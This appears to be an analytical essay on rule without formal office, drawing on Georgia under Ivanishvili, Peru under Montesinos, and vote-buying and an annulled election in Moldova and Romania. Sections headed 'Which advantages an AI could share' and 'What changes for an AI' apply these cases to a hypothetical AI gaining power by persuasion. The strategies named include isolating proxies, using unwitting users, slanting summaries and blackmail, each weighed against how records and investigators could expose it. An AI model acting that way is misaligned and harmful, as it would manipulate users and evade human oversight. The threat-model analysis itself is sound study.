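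Business partners have also been at risk. Giorgi Bachiashvili, a former confidant of Ivanishvili, fled the country and received the maximum sentence of eleven years in a case that also involved Ivanishvili, according to OC Media's *Tbilisi court sentences former Ivanishvili confidant to 11 years in absentia*.

If Ivanishvili is behind these prosecutions, they show that he can punish people who worked for him. They also suggest that he did not supervise them closely. A court found in July 2026 that a relative of Liluashvili had channelled bribes from fraudulent call centres, and OCCRP's *Protected Fraud* (2026) describes monthly payments to Liluashvili himself. The trial was closed to the public, so outsiders cannot check the evidence. If the findings are correct, Liluashvili was running a racket while Ivanishvili trusted him with the security service, and Ivanishvili either tolerated it or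 did not know.

### What the lack of office spared him

Ivanishvili has not had to stand for election himself since 2012, so he has avoided term limits and personal defeat, but he has still depended on his party's results. He returned as party chairman before the 2018 presidential election and as honorary chairman ten months before the 2024 parliamentary election. Imnadze observed that the party paid special attention to Ivanishvili before elections and treated his support as the source of its legitimacy.

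Members of parliament cannot put routine questions to a private citizen as they can to a minister, but ministers did not answer many questions either. In the spring session of 2019, government representatives ignored 20 of the 32 summonses initiated by opposition groups. Parliament can also question people outside the government by setting up an investigative commission, but the majority allowed only one between 2012 and 2020. When eight opposition politicians refused to appear before a later commission, courts sentenced them to seven or eight months in prison and banned them from public office for two years. The Georgian parliament can thus make private citizens answer to it when the majority wants it to. Ivanishvili was protected because he controlled the majority, and he would probably have had the same protection as prime minister.

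Georgian public officials have to declare what they own. Ivanishvili held no office, so he had not had to do this since 2013, according to Transparency International Georgia's 2020 report. Georgia also had no register of companies' real owners, so journalists struggled to trace his interests. Garibashvili, whom Ivanishvili is said to have chosen for office, did have to file declarations, and prosecutors used false statements in them as part of the case against him.

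Criminal law, however, also applies to private citizens. If Ivanishvili's critics are right, the loyalty of prosecutors and judges protected him from it. A prosecutor who stopped being loyal could investigate him at any time, and he would have no official immunity.

### Protest without a resignation to demand

Georgians have known about Ivanishvili's role for years, and local organizations were writing about informal rule long before the present crisis. They lacked a remedy even though they knew who was behind the government. As Imnadze told JAMnews, demanding a prime minister's resignation may have no effect because another will take over, and the person who makes the decisions has no post to resign from.

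The largest protests began on 28 November 2024, after the prime minister announced that the government would suspend preparations for EU accession talks until 2028. An informal ruler who wants to change a country's foreign policy still needs an official to announce the change, and the announcement gives opponents a specific decision to protest against and a date to start. Caucasian Knot reported that activists in Tbilisi held their 698th consecutive day of protest in late October 2026.

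The opposition has since put his name in its slogan. JAMnews' *‘Georgia without Ivanishvili’* (2026) describes a new campaign of rallies under that title. The next large rally is planned for 28 November 2026, the second anniversary of the protests. The Messenger's *The News in Brief* (2026) reports that in June a leader of the Droa party had already said Ivanishvili was "personally" responsible for the health of the party's imprisoned leader.

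Publicly identifying Ivanishvili as Georgia's ruler has not removed him from power, and the government has made protest riskier. New legislation allows up to three years in prison for systematic acts meant to create the impression that the government lacks legitimacy. Georgian civil society groups, cited by the European Parliament, count 48 political prisoners and 68 other people in pre-trial detention on politically motivated charges. These risks raise *c* in the official's calculation from the first section. The chance of success, *q*, may be low even though everybody can see the offence, because the courts, police and parliament are on the same side.

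The ruling party holds 89 of the 150 seats in parliament and is asking the Constitutional Court to ban five rivals, according to The Rio Times' *Georgia Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (2026). Nine opposition parties formed an alliance in March 2026. Kobakhidze maintains that nobody came to the rallies against the ban, whereas Chkhikvadze (2026), in *Under Bidzina Ivanishvili, Georgian Dream slowly consumes itself*, argues that the party is losing support. Both claims are hard to test because most opposition parties boycotted the October 2025 local elections and ODIHR, invited too late, did not observe them.

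### How foreign governments responded

Georgia applied to join the EU in March 2022, and "deoligarchisation" became one of the conditions for membership. Observers widely took this to mean ending Ivanishvili's unofficial control. Such a demand is harder to enforce than one to repeal a law, because a government can say there is nothing to repeal. The European Parliament now asks for general rules on transparency, conflicts of interest and undue influence. In June 2026, Parliament regretted that Georgia had made no progress.

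By then, Ivanishvili's lack of a formal role had become a disadvantage. On 30 December 2023, two weeks after the EU granted Georgia candidate status, he announced his return as honorary chairman of his party, a title that carries none of the duties of a state office. The analyst Gia Khukhashvili, quoted in International IDEA's *Georgia’s eminence grise comes out of the shadows* (2023), saw the title as a technical way round the EU's condition and a precaution against sanctions for behind-the-scenes politics. Nobody outside Ivanishvili's circle can confirm the motive, but Kobakhidze used the title in just this way in his Dublin answer.

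Holding no state office did not protect Ivanishvili from American sanctions. On 27 December 2024 the US Treasury listed him personally under an executive order against harmful Russian activities abroad, as Civil.ge's *U.S. Sanctions Bidzina Ivanishvili* reported. The State Department said he had undermined Georgia's democratic and European future for Russia's benefit. The order did not require him to hold office. The Treasury limited the sanctions' effect the same day with a licence that allows dealings with companies he owns, though not with him, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Updates for 28-Dec-2024* (2024). The Jamestown Foundation's *Informal Georgian Leader Bidzina Ivanishvili Faces U.S. Sanctions* says the sanctions do cover transactions arising from his court case in Singapore against a Credit Suisse trust company. The sanctions were still in force in June 2026.

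The EU has not followed with sanctions of its own. These need the agreement of every member state, and Orbán's government blocked them. After that government fell, the European Parliament urged its successor to lift the veto. But in November 2026 the enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, said that most member states did not agree to sanctions on Ivanishvili and his colleagues, according to a Georgian-language summary by Geotimes.

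The EU has acted against officials instead. Since March 2026, holders of Georgian diplomatic, official and service passports have needed visas. Euronews' *EU to extend visa restrictions on Georgian officials until 2029* (2026) reported on 4 December that the EU was set to extend visa restrictions on Georgian officials until 2029. A measure based on official passports targets people in state service and can miss the person who is said to instruct them. Ministers will discuss further measures in January, according to Euronews' *EU to discuss new measures against Georgia in January, Kallas says* (2026).

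Ivanishvili's lack of office made it harder to specify what Georgia should change, but it is uncertain whether it also delayed the foreign response. The American sanctions came four years after Transparency International Georgia's report, but Georgia's government had kept up its bid for EU membership until 2024, which gave Western governments a reason to be patient. The EU also took twelve years to suspend part of Hungary's funding, even though Orbán held office openly.

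### Which advantages an AI could share

Holding no office gave Ivanishvili modest advantages. He did not have to declare his assets and had no post to resign from. Prime ministers took the blame for unpopular decisions, and restrictions on officials might not apply to him. An AI that gained power by persuasion would share these advantages, although regulators could demand records from the company that runs it.

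Ivanishvili's wealth mattered more, because it gave him a staff of dependants whom he could place in ministries and paid for debt relief just before a vote. He owned his fortune and could go to court in Bermuda or Singapore to defend it. An AI might come to control money, but it would have to hold it in the name of a person or company, who could take the money or answer a prosecutor's questions.

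Ivanishvili's fame and his victory in 2012 made him publicly known as the country's ruler, which money could not easily have done. Officials called him "Grandmaster" and thanked him in public, and each tribute showed other officials whom their colleagues obeyed. An official who thought of refusing an order would therefore expect to stand alone. A publicly known ruler can thus use the coordination problem to keep his own subordinates obedient. A hidden AI could not, because its unwitting proxies would not know that they had a common patron to please or fear. Each could ignore advice that seemed odd without expecting punishment, so the AI would have to persuade them one at a time and keep persuading them.

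Ivanishvili also held office first. His former lawyer, who later became prosecutor general, entered government in 2012, while Ivanishvili was prime minister. Georgia is therefore evidence that someone can keep power after leaving office, which is easier than gaining power without ever having held office. An AI that a ruling party openly praised and consulted would be closer to his position than a hidden AI would. Protesters could put its name on their banners too, but its developer could withdraw it, which nobody can do to Ivanishvili.

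## Peru in the 1990s: governing through bought judges, politicians and broadcasters

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran much of the Peruvian state in the 1990s, relied on secret deals, whereas Bidzina Ivanishvili's power over his subordinates was common knowledge in Georgia. Montesinos held no elected office, but he was President Alberto Fujimori's adviser and, in all but title, the head of the National Intelligence Service. The army had dishonourably discharged him on charges of selling secret documents to the United States, and he had later worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers.

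Fujimori won the presidency in 1990 as a political novice without an established party, and Montesinos connected him to the army. Within a year, retired generals warned American intelligence officers that Peru's intelligence service was in effect running the state. By 1995, three years after Fujimori's self-coup, Peru again had elections, an opposition and private television. Montesinos kept these institutions in place and paid people inside them to do as he asked.

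### What he paid

Montesinos demanded receipts for his bribes and filmed many of the payments, so the evidence is unusually good. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) compares the sizes of the bribes, using receipts, testimony, congressional reports and transcripts of 66 recorded meetings. Its figures cover 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos's main goal was to win Fujimori a third term.

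| | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000–10,000 for senior judges | About $250,000 | Three of five on the Supreme Court, and friendly judges for sensitive cases in lower courts |
| Politicians | $5,000–20,000 | Under $300,000 | Ten of the 69 opposition members of Congress |
| Television owners | $500,000–1.5 million for the three largest channels | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

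The total for judges is the least certain. Receipts account for only about $100,000 a month, and McMillan and Zoido guessed the rest because they had no figures for 26 judges who had reportedly taken bribes. Even so, bribing television broadcasters cost roughly ten times as much as bribing either judges or members of Congress.

One reason television owners received larger bribes than judges is that they were richer, so a few thousand dollars would not have impressed them. But their channels were also deep in debt, which made them more willing to take bribes. McMillan and Zoido therefore offer two further explanations.

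Television channels had more bargaining power with Montesinos than politicians or judges did. After the 2000 election, Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, ten short of a majority. Montesinos bribed twelve opposition members to switch sides and five more to stay in their parties as informants. More politicians were willing to take bribes than he needed, so few could hold out for a high price. Judges also had little bargaining power, because a 1995 reform had created "provisional" judges whom the government could dismiss, and by 1997 they made up 73 percent of the judiciary. But a single television channel that refused a bribe could broadcast damaging reports to most of the country, however many others Montesinos had bought.

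The second explanation is that television helps citizens overcome their coordination problem. A newspaper reader may learn of a crime without knowing whether anyone else has heard of it. When a popular channel broadcasts the evidence, viewers also know that millions of others have seen it, so each has more reason to expect company in the street. McMillan and Zoido express the point with a function *V*(*M*, *J*), the value of control to Montesinos. *M* is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he does not, and *J* does the same for the judiciary. They argue that

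*V*(1, 1) > *V*(1, 0) > 0, but *V*(0, 1) = 0.

Controlling the courts helped him only if he also controlled the media.

McMillan and Zoido conclude from the size of the bribes that television was the strongest check on the government. The bribes alone cannot establish this, because their size also depended on how many people in each group Montesinos needed to bribe. If the Supreme Court could have acted only unanimously, every judge would have been expensive too. The way the government fell is better evidence for their conclusion.

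### How he held people to their deals

Montesinos had some of the people he bribed sign written agreements. No court would have enforced these, so they were useful mainly as evidence against the people who signed them. One contract gave him control of Channel 2's news for $500,000 a month, and he kept the only copy. Congressmen who switched sides signed a promise to take instructions from him.

To keep people loyal, Montesinos usually paid them in monthly instalments, so that anyone who defected would lose future income, and he let them bargain for more than the minimum. He also used state favours. He arranged help with lawsuits and tax problems, and the government became the country's biggest advertiser. He controlled military promotions and filled all seventeen of the top posts, thirteen of them with men who had been cadets with him.

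The government could punish a broadcaster that turned against it, but doing so provoked protest. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, turned against the government in 1997 and broadcast a report that Montesinos's income far exceeded his salary. The Interior Ministry stripped Ivcher, who had been born in Israel, of his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own television channels, so a compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders. Each step had a legal form, but people in Lima demonstrated, Peru's bishops protested and the US House of Representatives passed a resolution condemning the interference. Ivcher later said that he had turned down a $19 million bribe six months before losing his citizenship.

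Montesinos filmed the payments even though every tape showed him committing a crime. McMillan and Zoido suggest three reasons. The tapes proved that the other person had taken the money, so he could threaten anyone who might betray him, though he could carry out the threat only if the whole scheme was already collapsing. The tapes could also bring down President Fujimori, who therefore could not safely dismiss him. Finally, they helped him keep track of what more than 1,600 people had promised. He told some of these people that he was filming, which makes sense if the tapes were partly a threat.

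### The video of September 2000

Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, Montesinos's trusted bookkeeper, took one of the tapes from his office. It showed Montesinos paying an opposition congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to support Fujimori. Two other opposition congressmen obtained the tape, and one of them played it at a press conference in a Lima hotel on 14 September 2000, less than four months after Fujimori's re-election.

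Montesinos, the intelligence chief, ordered the television owners to play the story down, telling them, "If I am screwed, then so are all of you." But he had never bought Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers, and it showed the video repeatedly. Its owners, who also published the newspaper *El Comercio*, may have valued their reputation too highly to sell, and Montesinos may also have thought the channel too small to matter. Activists put up large screens in the streets so that people without cable could watch. Kouri then said on television that the money was a personal loan from Montesinos, which probably spread the story further.

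The bought channels also began to show the tape, perhaps because too many people already knew about it. When Fujimori threatened to fire Montesinos, Montesinos threatened to release more tapes. The government collapsed. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

The video had such an effect partly because the government was already weak. Economic growth had slowed to 1.2 percent a year, and the blatant rigging of the 2000 election had brought protesters into the streets. Montesinos had answered earlier corruption reports in independent newspapers with denials and counter-accusations, but film of him handing over cash was harder to deny. Later tapes showed him counting out bundles of money for television executives. Sally Bowen, a journalist who co-wrote a book about him, says in American RadioWorks' *The "Vladivideos"* that these tapes shocked ordinary Peruvians because the stations' owners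 were already very rich.

Evidence of this kind does not always bring a government down. In Ukraine, also in 2000, an opposition politician released tapes on which President Leonid Kuchma ordered officials to harass opponents and manipulate an election. One of Kuchma's bodyguards had made the recordings. Thousands protested, but Kuchma waited them out and stayed in power.

About 1,600 Peruvians faced criminal charges for their part in the network. Montesinos is still in prison at 81. In November 2026, a court ruled that two of his sentences must be added together rather than merged, which keeps him there until 30 September 2037 (Romero Calle, 2026, *Ex asesor presidencial Vladimiro Montesinos permanecerá en prisión hasta septiembre de 2037*). Those sentences are for killings by a covert military group (La Prensa Austral, 2026, *Confirman que Vladimiro Montesinos, exasesor de Alberto Fujimori,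 continuará en prisión*). Fujimori's daughter Keiko is now Peru's president.

### The arithmetic of secrecy

The people Montesinos paid were witting proxies, meaning they knew whom they were acting for. Any of them could talk, and the risk of exposure grows quickly with their number. Suppose each proxy has a 1 percent chance of exposing the scheme in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that *N* proxies all keep the secret for a year is then 0.99^*N*, which is about 37 percent for 100 proxies and 0.004 percent for 1,000.

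If each member had a 1 percent chance per year of exposing Montesinos, a network of 1,600 would have roughly one chance in ten million of lasting a year. His network lasted much longer, although it may never have had 1,600 members at the same time. Either each proxy's chance of exposing him was far below 1 percent a year, or the calculation leaves something out.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the leak rate from three secrets that came out:

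- the American National Security Agency's PRISM programme of internet surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013
- the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis
- a scandal over unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI

Grimes assumed that each secret had reached at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 of the agency's employees as conspirators for six years, which gives a leak rate of about 4 in a million per person per year. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives a rate sixty times higher. If *p* is the leak rate, *N* the number of conspirators and *t* the time in years, his formula for the probability of exposure is

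*L* = 1 − e^(−*t* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)).

At the lowest leak rate, a group that wants to keep its risk of exposure below 5 percent for ten years can have at most 1,257 members. But the result depends heavily on which leak rate is right. For a network of 1,600 people over three years, the formula gives a 2 percent chance of exposure at the PRISM rate and 62 percent at the FBI rate.

The formula also understates the risk of exposure for large groups. Grimes uses the probability of at least one leak in a year instead of the average number of leaks, which his model requires. With 1,000 proxies and a leak rate of 1 percent, his formula gives the secret a 37 percent chance of lasting a year, while the direct calculation gives 0.004 percent. At the PRISM rate, the difference is negligible for a group of a few thousand. At the FBI rate, it already matters for 1,600 people over three years, whose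 chance of exposure is 69 percent by the direct calculation and 62 percent by his formula.

Readers found a separate mistake soon after publication. nmrqip (2016) pointed out in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, that some of Grimes's curves for shrinking groups fell over time, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the equations, but the results for groups of constant size did not change.

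*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) makes more basic objections. The sample can't include secrets that never came out, so the estimated leak rate may be too high. Grimes also counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as people who could have revealed PRISM, though most of them presumably knew nothing about it. He chose the larger count deliberately to favour the conspirators, since it lowers the estimated leak rate per person. But he also counted whole organizations when he applied the model to alleged conspiracies, including all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, and there the large count makes exposure look more likely.

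Hagen also denies that one leak is enough to expose a secret. Other insiders had described the NSA's surveillance before Snowden, with little effect, because they lacked his documents. Events in Peru support this point, since Ivcher's channel and the independent newspapers had reported on Montesinos for years before anyone produced a tape. Hagen still accepts that, other things being equal, a larger conspiracy is more likely to be exposed.

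### When one person's silence depends on another's

In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes later applied his model to claims about COVID-19 and described leaks as independent and "memoryless" events. In Peru, the chance of a leak depended on earlier leaks. While the network looked secure, talking was dangerous and probably useless, because the tabloids would have smeared an honest judge and the main channels would have ignored the story. Once the Kouri video was out, staying silent offered much less protection. Prosecutors later offered Montesinos's subordinates shorter sentences for testifying against him.

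This kind of dependence can keep a large network secret for much longer. Suppose nine years in ten are quiet, and in a quiet year each proxy has only a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the scheme. In the tenth year there is a crisis and the chance rises to 9.1 percent. The average is still 1 percent a year. But the chance that 100 proxies keep the secret through a randomly chosen year is now

0.9 × 0.999^100 + 0.1 × 0.909^100 ≈ 0.81,

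or 81 percent instead of 37. For 1,000 proxies it is about 33 percent instead of 0.004. The scheme is fairly safe in quiet years and almost certain to fail in a crisis, when many people may talk at once.

Some proxies could also prove more than others. A bribed judge could confess to one set of payments, but Pinchi Pinchi had access to the tapes. Montesinos's greatest risk therefore came from someone who helped him manage the network, and he needed that help because the network was so large.

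### What changes for an AI

An AI that gains power by persuasion could manage many proxies with less help. Montesinos handed out envelopes in person and, by his own account, met the television owners every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news. An AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once and, if it has access to its records, remember what it told each person, so it would have less need for a bookkeeper who might betray it.

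An AI could also keep its proxies unaware of one another. The television owners knew that Montesinos had bought their competitors, so any of them could have described much of the system. A proxy who knows only about their own dealings with an AI has less to confess, and is easier to dismiss as one person with an odd experience. Suppose each of 1,000 proxies still has a 1 percent chance of talking each year, but only one confession in ten convinces anybody. Each proxy's chance of exposing the scheme falls to 0.1 percent a year, and the scheme's chance of lasting a year rises from 0.004 percent to about 37 percent. Separation would not always help, since the Kouri video showed only a single bribe and still started the collapse.

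An AI could also use unwitting proxies. The secrecy calculation does not apply to them because they have no secret to reveal. People often contribute to schemes unknowingly. The philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen quotes, notes that FBI agents may have relied on forensic evidence without knowing how dubious it was. Montesinos probably had unwitting helpers too, since a newsreader could follow an owner's instructions without knowing about the contract behind them.

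The risk from an unwitting proxy is that they notice something strange. A legislator's aide who asks a chatbot to summarize a bill may never realize that the summary is slanted. If the chatbot keeps urging the aide to delete the clause on inspections, the aide may wonder why, or may just assume that the chatbot has made a mistake. Any one person's chance of discovering the scheme could therefore be tiny, but a popular AI system has a very large number of users. If each of a million people had a one-in-a-million chance a year of discovering and proving the manipulation, the scheme would have the same 37 percent chance of lasting a year as one with 100 witting proxies who each had a 1 percent chance of exposing it. The users' discoveries might not be independent either, because one report could prompt other users to review their own conversations and researchers to test the system.

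Montesinos could also protect or punish people in ways that an AI could not. He could help a congressman in court or a banker with his taxes, and he could take away a broadcaster's citizenship. An AI with money could pay people, as paid networks run from abroad do, but it could not stop a prosecutor from investigating them. It could try to blackmail people with what they had told it in private. Montesinos did something similar with film from hidden cameras in a brothel. His victims had little hope of help from the courts or the army, because he influenced both, while an AI's victims could go to the police. An unwitting proxy who was threatened would also learn that the AI was trying to control them.

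Records could also expose a misaligned AI. Montesinos chose which meetings to film and kept the tapes in his own office, and one still got out. An AI's conversations usually leave records on servers that a company controls, and the other person may keep a copy. Investigators would have to know what to look for among a huge number of ordinary conversations. But once they found one suspicious case, they could search for similar ones, and the exact wording would be harder to dispute than someone's memory of a meeting.

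People who unknowingly act for the AI would also have much less reason to protect it. The people Montesinos paid had committed crimes, so exposing him meant exposing themselves. An aide who innocently followed bad advice may be embarrassed to report it but has far less to fear from doing so.

Some of the help Montesinos bought would be hard to get from people who did not know they were doing something wrong. A legislator might vote for a harmful bill after hearing good arguments for it. It is harder to imagine twelve members of Congress innocently joining the president's party within weeks of winning seats for the opposition, or a judge innocently taking a television channel from its owner. An AI that needed acts like these would probably have to recruit people who knew they were doing something wrong, even if they did not know they were doing it for an AI. Any of them could reveal what they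 had done, so the risk of exposure would again grow with their number.

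## Moldova and Romania, 2024 to 2025: political influence from abroad

Ilan Shor, a Moldovan businessman, has much less need for secrecy than Vladimiro Montesinos did, because he works from Moscow, while Montesinos lived in the country he was corrupting. In April 2023 a Moldovan court sentenced Shor in absentia to 15 years in prison for fraud and money laundering, and two months later the Constitutional Court banned his party. Moldovan authorities say that he has since paid voters and political parties to serve Russian interests. He denies wrongdoing. In neighbouring Romania, the Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in December 2024 because of a covert online campaign, and Romanians still disagree about who was behind it.

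### How Shor's network paid voters

Moldova has about 2.6 million people and has been a candidate for EU membership since 2022. Before its local elections of November 2023, members of Chance, a party linked to Shor, promised voters between €25 and €150 each, according to police accounts in *Shor: Moscow's Man in Moldova*. The authorities estimated the scheme's funding at about $5 million and barred Chance two days before the vote.

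In 2024 the recruitment moved to people's phones, where a Telegram channel explained how to open an account at Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank with ties to the defence sector. The money probably arrived through Mir, a Russian payment system that gets round Western sanctions, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia allegedly spent $39mn to buy votes in Moldova*. Police hinted that the organizers had made the scheme resemble a game to obscure its purpose. The Kyiv Independent reported that recipients received instructions through Telegram on how to vote and spread disinformation about the EU. Couriers also handed out cash, but people paid through the bank might never have to meet anyone from the network.

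The official figures come mostly from Moldova's police chief, Viorel Cernăuțeanu. He said that Moldovans had received $15 million from Russia in September 2024 (The Moscow Times, 2024). *Moldova police say businessman Shor channelled $24 million to pay off voters* (Dysa, 2024) reports his figure for October, a further $24 million. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports about one million transfers, and DW cites a police count of some 138,000 people involved in the network since April. That averages about $283 per person, in about seven payments of roughly $39 each. Cernăuțeanu thought the total might exceed 300,000 people once cash payments were included.

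The network was clearly large, but these figures don't establish its exact size. RFE/RL noted at the time that police had released no direct evidence of vote-buying, and a later report by international observers gives 138,000 as a number of accounts and transactions, not people.

It was also expensive. Montesinos spent roughly $3.5 million a month on judges, politicians and broadcasters. According to the police figures, Shor's network spent more than four times as much in September 2024 and nearly seven times as much in October, or more than twice as much in each month after adjusting for inflation. A bribed judge can decide many cases, but a bribed voter has only one vote and can take the money and vote the other way. Buyers can try to prevent this by asking for a photograph of the marked ballot. At the 2025 election, Moldovan police registered 99 reports of people photographing ballots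 and issued fines in 66 cases.

Shor's group also funded parties, including some that were not openly pro-Russian. In November 2026 prosecutors sent him to trial for secretly giving $452,700 to a party called the Alliance of Liberals and Democrats for Europe, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *Ilan Șor, trimis din nou în judecată* (2026). They say he had a member of parliament persuade a politician to take over a party with pro-European views so that it would act in his group's interests. If the plan had worked, people who voted for the party because they opposed Shor would have helped him without knowing it.

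### The votes of autumn 2024

On 20 October 2024 Moldovans voted in a presidential election and in a referendum on writing the goal of EU membership into the constitution. Police said the network had told its recruits to reject the EU proposal and support a particular presidential candidate. The proposal passed with 50.35 percent of the vote, a margin of about 10,500 votes. The pro-European president, Maia Sandu, won the run-off on 3 November with about 55 percent.

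If some 5,300 people had switched from yes to no, the referendum would have failed. That is fewer than 4 percent of the 138,000. But nobody knows how many votes the payments changed, because many recipients may have opposed the EU anyway and others may have ignored their instructions. The network was also not the only source of unfairness. ODIHR's *Moldova 2024 presidential election and constitutional referendum* found both votes well managed but criticized media coverage that favoured Sandu.

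By late October, police had fined about 500 people for "passive electoral corruption". Police could reach the people who took the money much more easily than the man accused of sending it.

### What Moldova did before the 2025 election

Moldova held its next parliamentary election on 28 September 2025. In June, Sandu's Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS) had used its majority to pass a law against electoral corruption, which the opposition voted against. The law amended thirteen existing laws and made it an offence to promise voters a benefit. According to ODIHR's *Republic of Moldova Parliamentary Elections 28 September 2025* (2026), the authorities carried out 848 searches and detained 122 people between mid-July and mid-October. Many people told the observers that these efforts were effective and that the stricter penalties deterred vote-buying. Meanwhile, the network had begun to use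 cryptocurrency and an app called TAITO.

The state had less success online. Moldovan agencies sent social media platforms about 1,000 requests to remove content during the campaign, and the platforms did not act on most of them. Officials told ODIHR that they had little bargaining power because the Moldovan market was so small. TikTok, however, said it had removed more than 100,000 fake accounts and found signs of paid commenters in Bangladesh.

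The measures against parties were the most disputed. In August a court suspended four parties without warning as alleged successors to Shor's banned party. In July 2026 an appeal court dissolved four parties on the same ground, and all four said they would appeal, according to the Ukrainian news site iPress (2026).

Two more parties lost their places within days of the vote. The justice ministry asked a court on 19 September to restrict Heart of Moldova, part of the main opposition bloc. The court agreed on 25 September, the election commission struck off the party's candidates the next day, and the Supreme Court rejected the appeal on 27 September. The commission had earlier said it had reasonable suspicions of serious breaches of the financing rules but could not conclusively confirm them. The Supreme Court relied on the intelligence service's information that the party had received about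 €1.2 million from Shor's organization. It reasoned that a provisional measure required only a plausible case and serious evidence of danger, not proof beyond doubt. The other party, Moldova Mare, lost its final appeal a few hours before the polls closed.

PAS won with about 50 percent of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats, eight fewer than in 2021. ODIHR judged the election competitive, but found that the late exclusions had limited the two parties' right to seek an effective remedy. It also criticized the intelligence service for blocking more than 85 websites in nine months without publishing its decisions. For voters from the breakaway region of Transnistria, the commission opened 12 polling stations and printed 23,500 ballots, down from 30 stations and 90,000 ballots the year before, citing past turnout and security. Two of the stations ran out of ballots.

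Some of these steps resemble executive aggrandizement. A governing party changed the election law three months before a vote, and courts removed its rivals based on an intelligence service's claims. Opposition politicians complained that the campaign against disinformation treated criticism of the government as a threat to peace. The resemblance is limited because journalists had independently documented the foreign money, voters still had a wide choice, and the ruling party lost seats. But citizens could not check the intelligence that mattered most in the last week. A leader with worse intentions could use the same procedure, and a real foreign threat would make its use easier to defend.

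### Romania annuls a presidential election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right nationalist, was almost unknown a few weeks before Romania's presidential election, according to PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*. On 24 November 2024 he came first with about 23 percent of the vote, after a campaign run mainly on TikTok. He had declared no campaign spending.

On 2 December the Constitutional Court confirmed the result. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes by the intelligence services and the interior ministry. According to the notes, some 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active in promoting Georgescu in the two weeks before the vote. One TikTok user had paid about $381,000 in a month to others who promoted Georgescu, and hackers had made more than 85,000 attempted attacks on election computer systems. Officials saw similarities to Russian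 operations elsewhere and suspected that a state was involved, but the published notes did not trace the accounts or the money to Moscow.

On 6 December, two days before Georgescu was due to face the centre-right candidate Elena Lasconi in a run-off, the court unanimously annulled the whole election. It acted on its own initiative, the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. According to OSW's *Romania* (2024), the judges found that Georgescu's campaign had used digital technologies and artificial intelligence in ways that broke the election code, that its funding was opaque, and that the other candidates had not had an equal chance.

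### Who paid for the campaign

Doubts about the foreign explanation soon followed. In late December 2024, the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. The party had its own candidate in the race and had called the annulment necessary. If Snoop was right, at least part of what looked like a foreign operation was a domestic party's advertising gone wrong. The analyst Gabriel Elefteriu, quoted by Brussels Signal (2025), went further, saying the documents offered no concrete evidence of Russian interference or of credible links between Georgescu and Russia.

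Nicușor Dan, who became president after the rerun, promised a report on the annulment, but it had still not appeared by the second anniversary of the ruling, according to Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026). By August 2026 the report's subject had grown to two decades of Russian operations against Romania and Europe, according to Popescu (2026), in *Surpriză de la Nicușor Dan*. In November, after the nationalist opposition party AUR published its own report, Dan said that the court had annulled the election because of undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence. He then explained that he had been speaking strictly of the legal grounds and was not denying that Russia had tried to manipulate the election, according to ACTMedia's *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference* (2026).

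Dan's distinction is legally sound but politically awkward. Investigators can show that a candidate who declared no spending benefited from paid promotion without knowing who was ultimately behind it. Voters, however, would probably accept so drastic a remedy more readily against a hostile state than against a candidate with faulty accounts. The claims in the two countries differ a good deal in how well the public evidence supports them:

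| Claim | Main public evidence | How far it was accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Shor's network paid Moldovan voters | Bank transfers, searches, journalists' investigations | Police fined recipients, and ODIHR found the scheme credible |
| Shor's organization funded Heart of Moldova | Information from the intelligence service | The Supreme Court found it plausible enough for a provisional ban |
| Georgescu's campaign had hidden funding | Payments on TikTok, set against a declaration of no spending | The Constitutional Court made it a ground for annulment |
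| Russia organized Georgescu's campaign | Similarities to earlier Russian operations | Widely believed but disputed, and by Dan's account not the legal ground |

### Did the annulment harm democracy?

Georgescu, AUR and another far-right party called the ruling a judicial coup but asked supporters to stop protesting in the streets, according to PISM (2024). Lasconi, who had reached the run-off, also condemned it. Prime Minister Marcel Ciolacu, who had narrowly missed the run-off, supported it. Abroad, officials in Brussels defended the decision, while the Kremlin and the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticized it. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) called it "extreme and deeply concerning" and noted that the same court had refused to annul the first round four days earlier.

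The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's body of constitutional lawyers, examined when constitutional courts should annul elections, without ruling on the Romanian facts. According to Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic*, it advised courts to annul an election only when irregularities have damaged its integrity beyond repair and annulment does less harm than letting the flawed result stand. It preferred that an election authority decide first and a constitutional court hear appeals. Nobody could appeal the Romanian annulment, and the human rights group APADOR-CH objected to this. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) also warned against annulling an election solely on the basis of classified intelligence, because the public cannot verify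 it.

The court's best defence is that it had very little time. A president elected two days later would have taken office before any thorough investigation could finish, and a later ruling could not easily have removed him. But the lack of time also explains why the evidence was thin, and after two more years there is still no agreed account.

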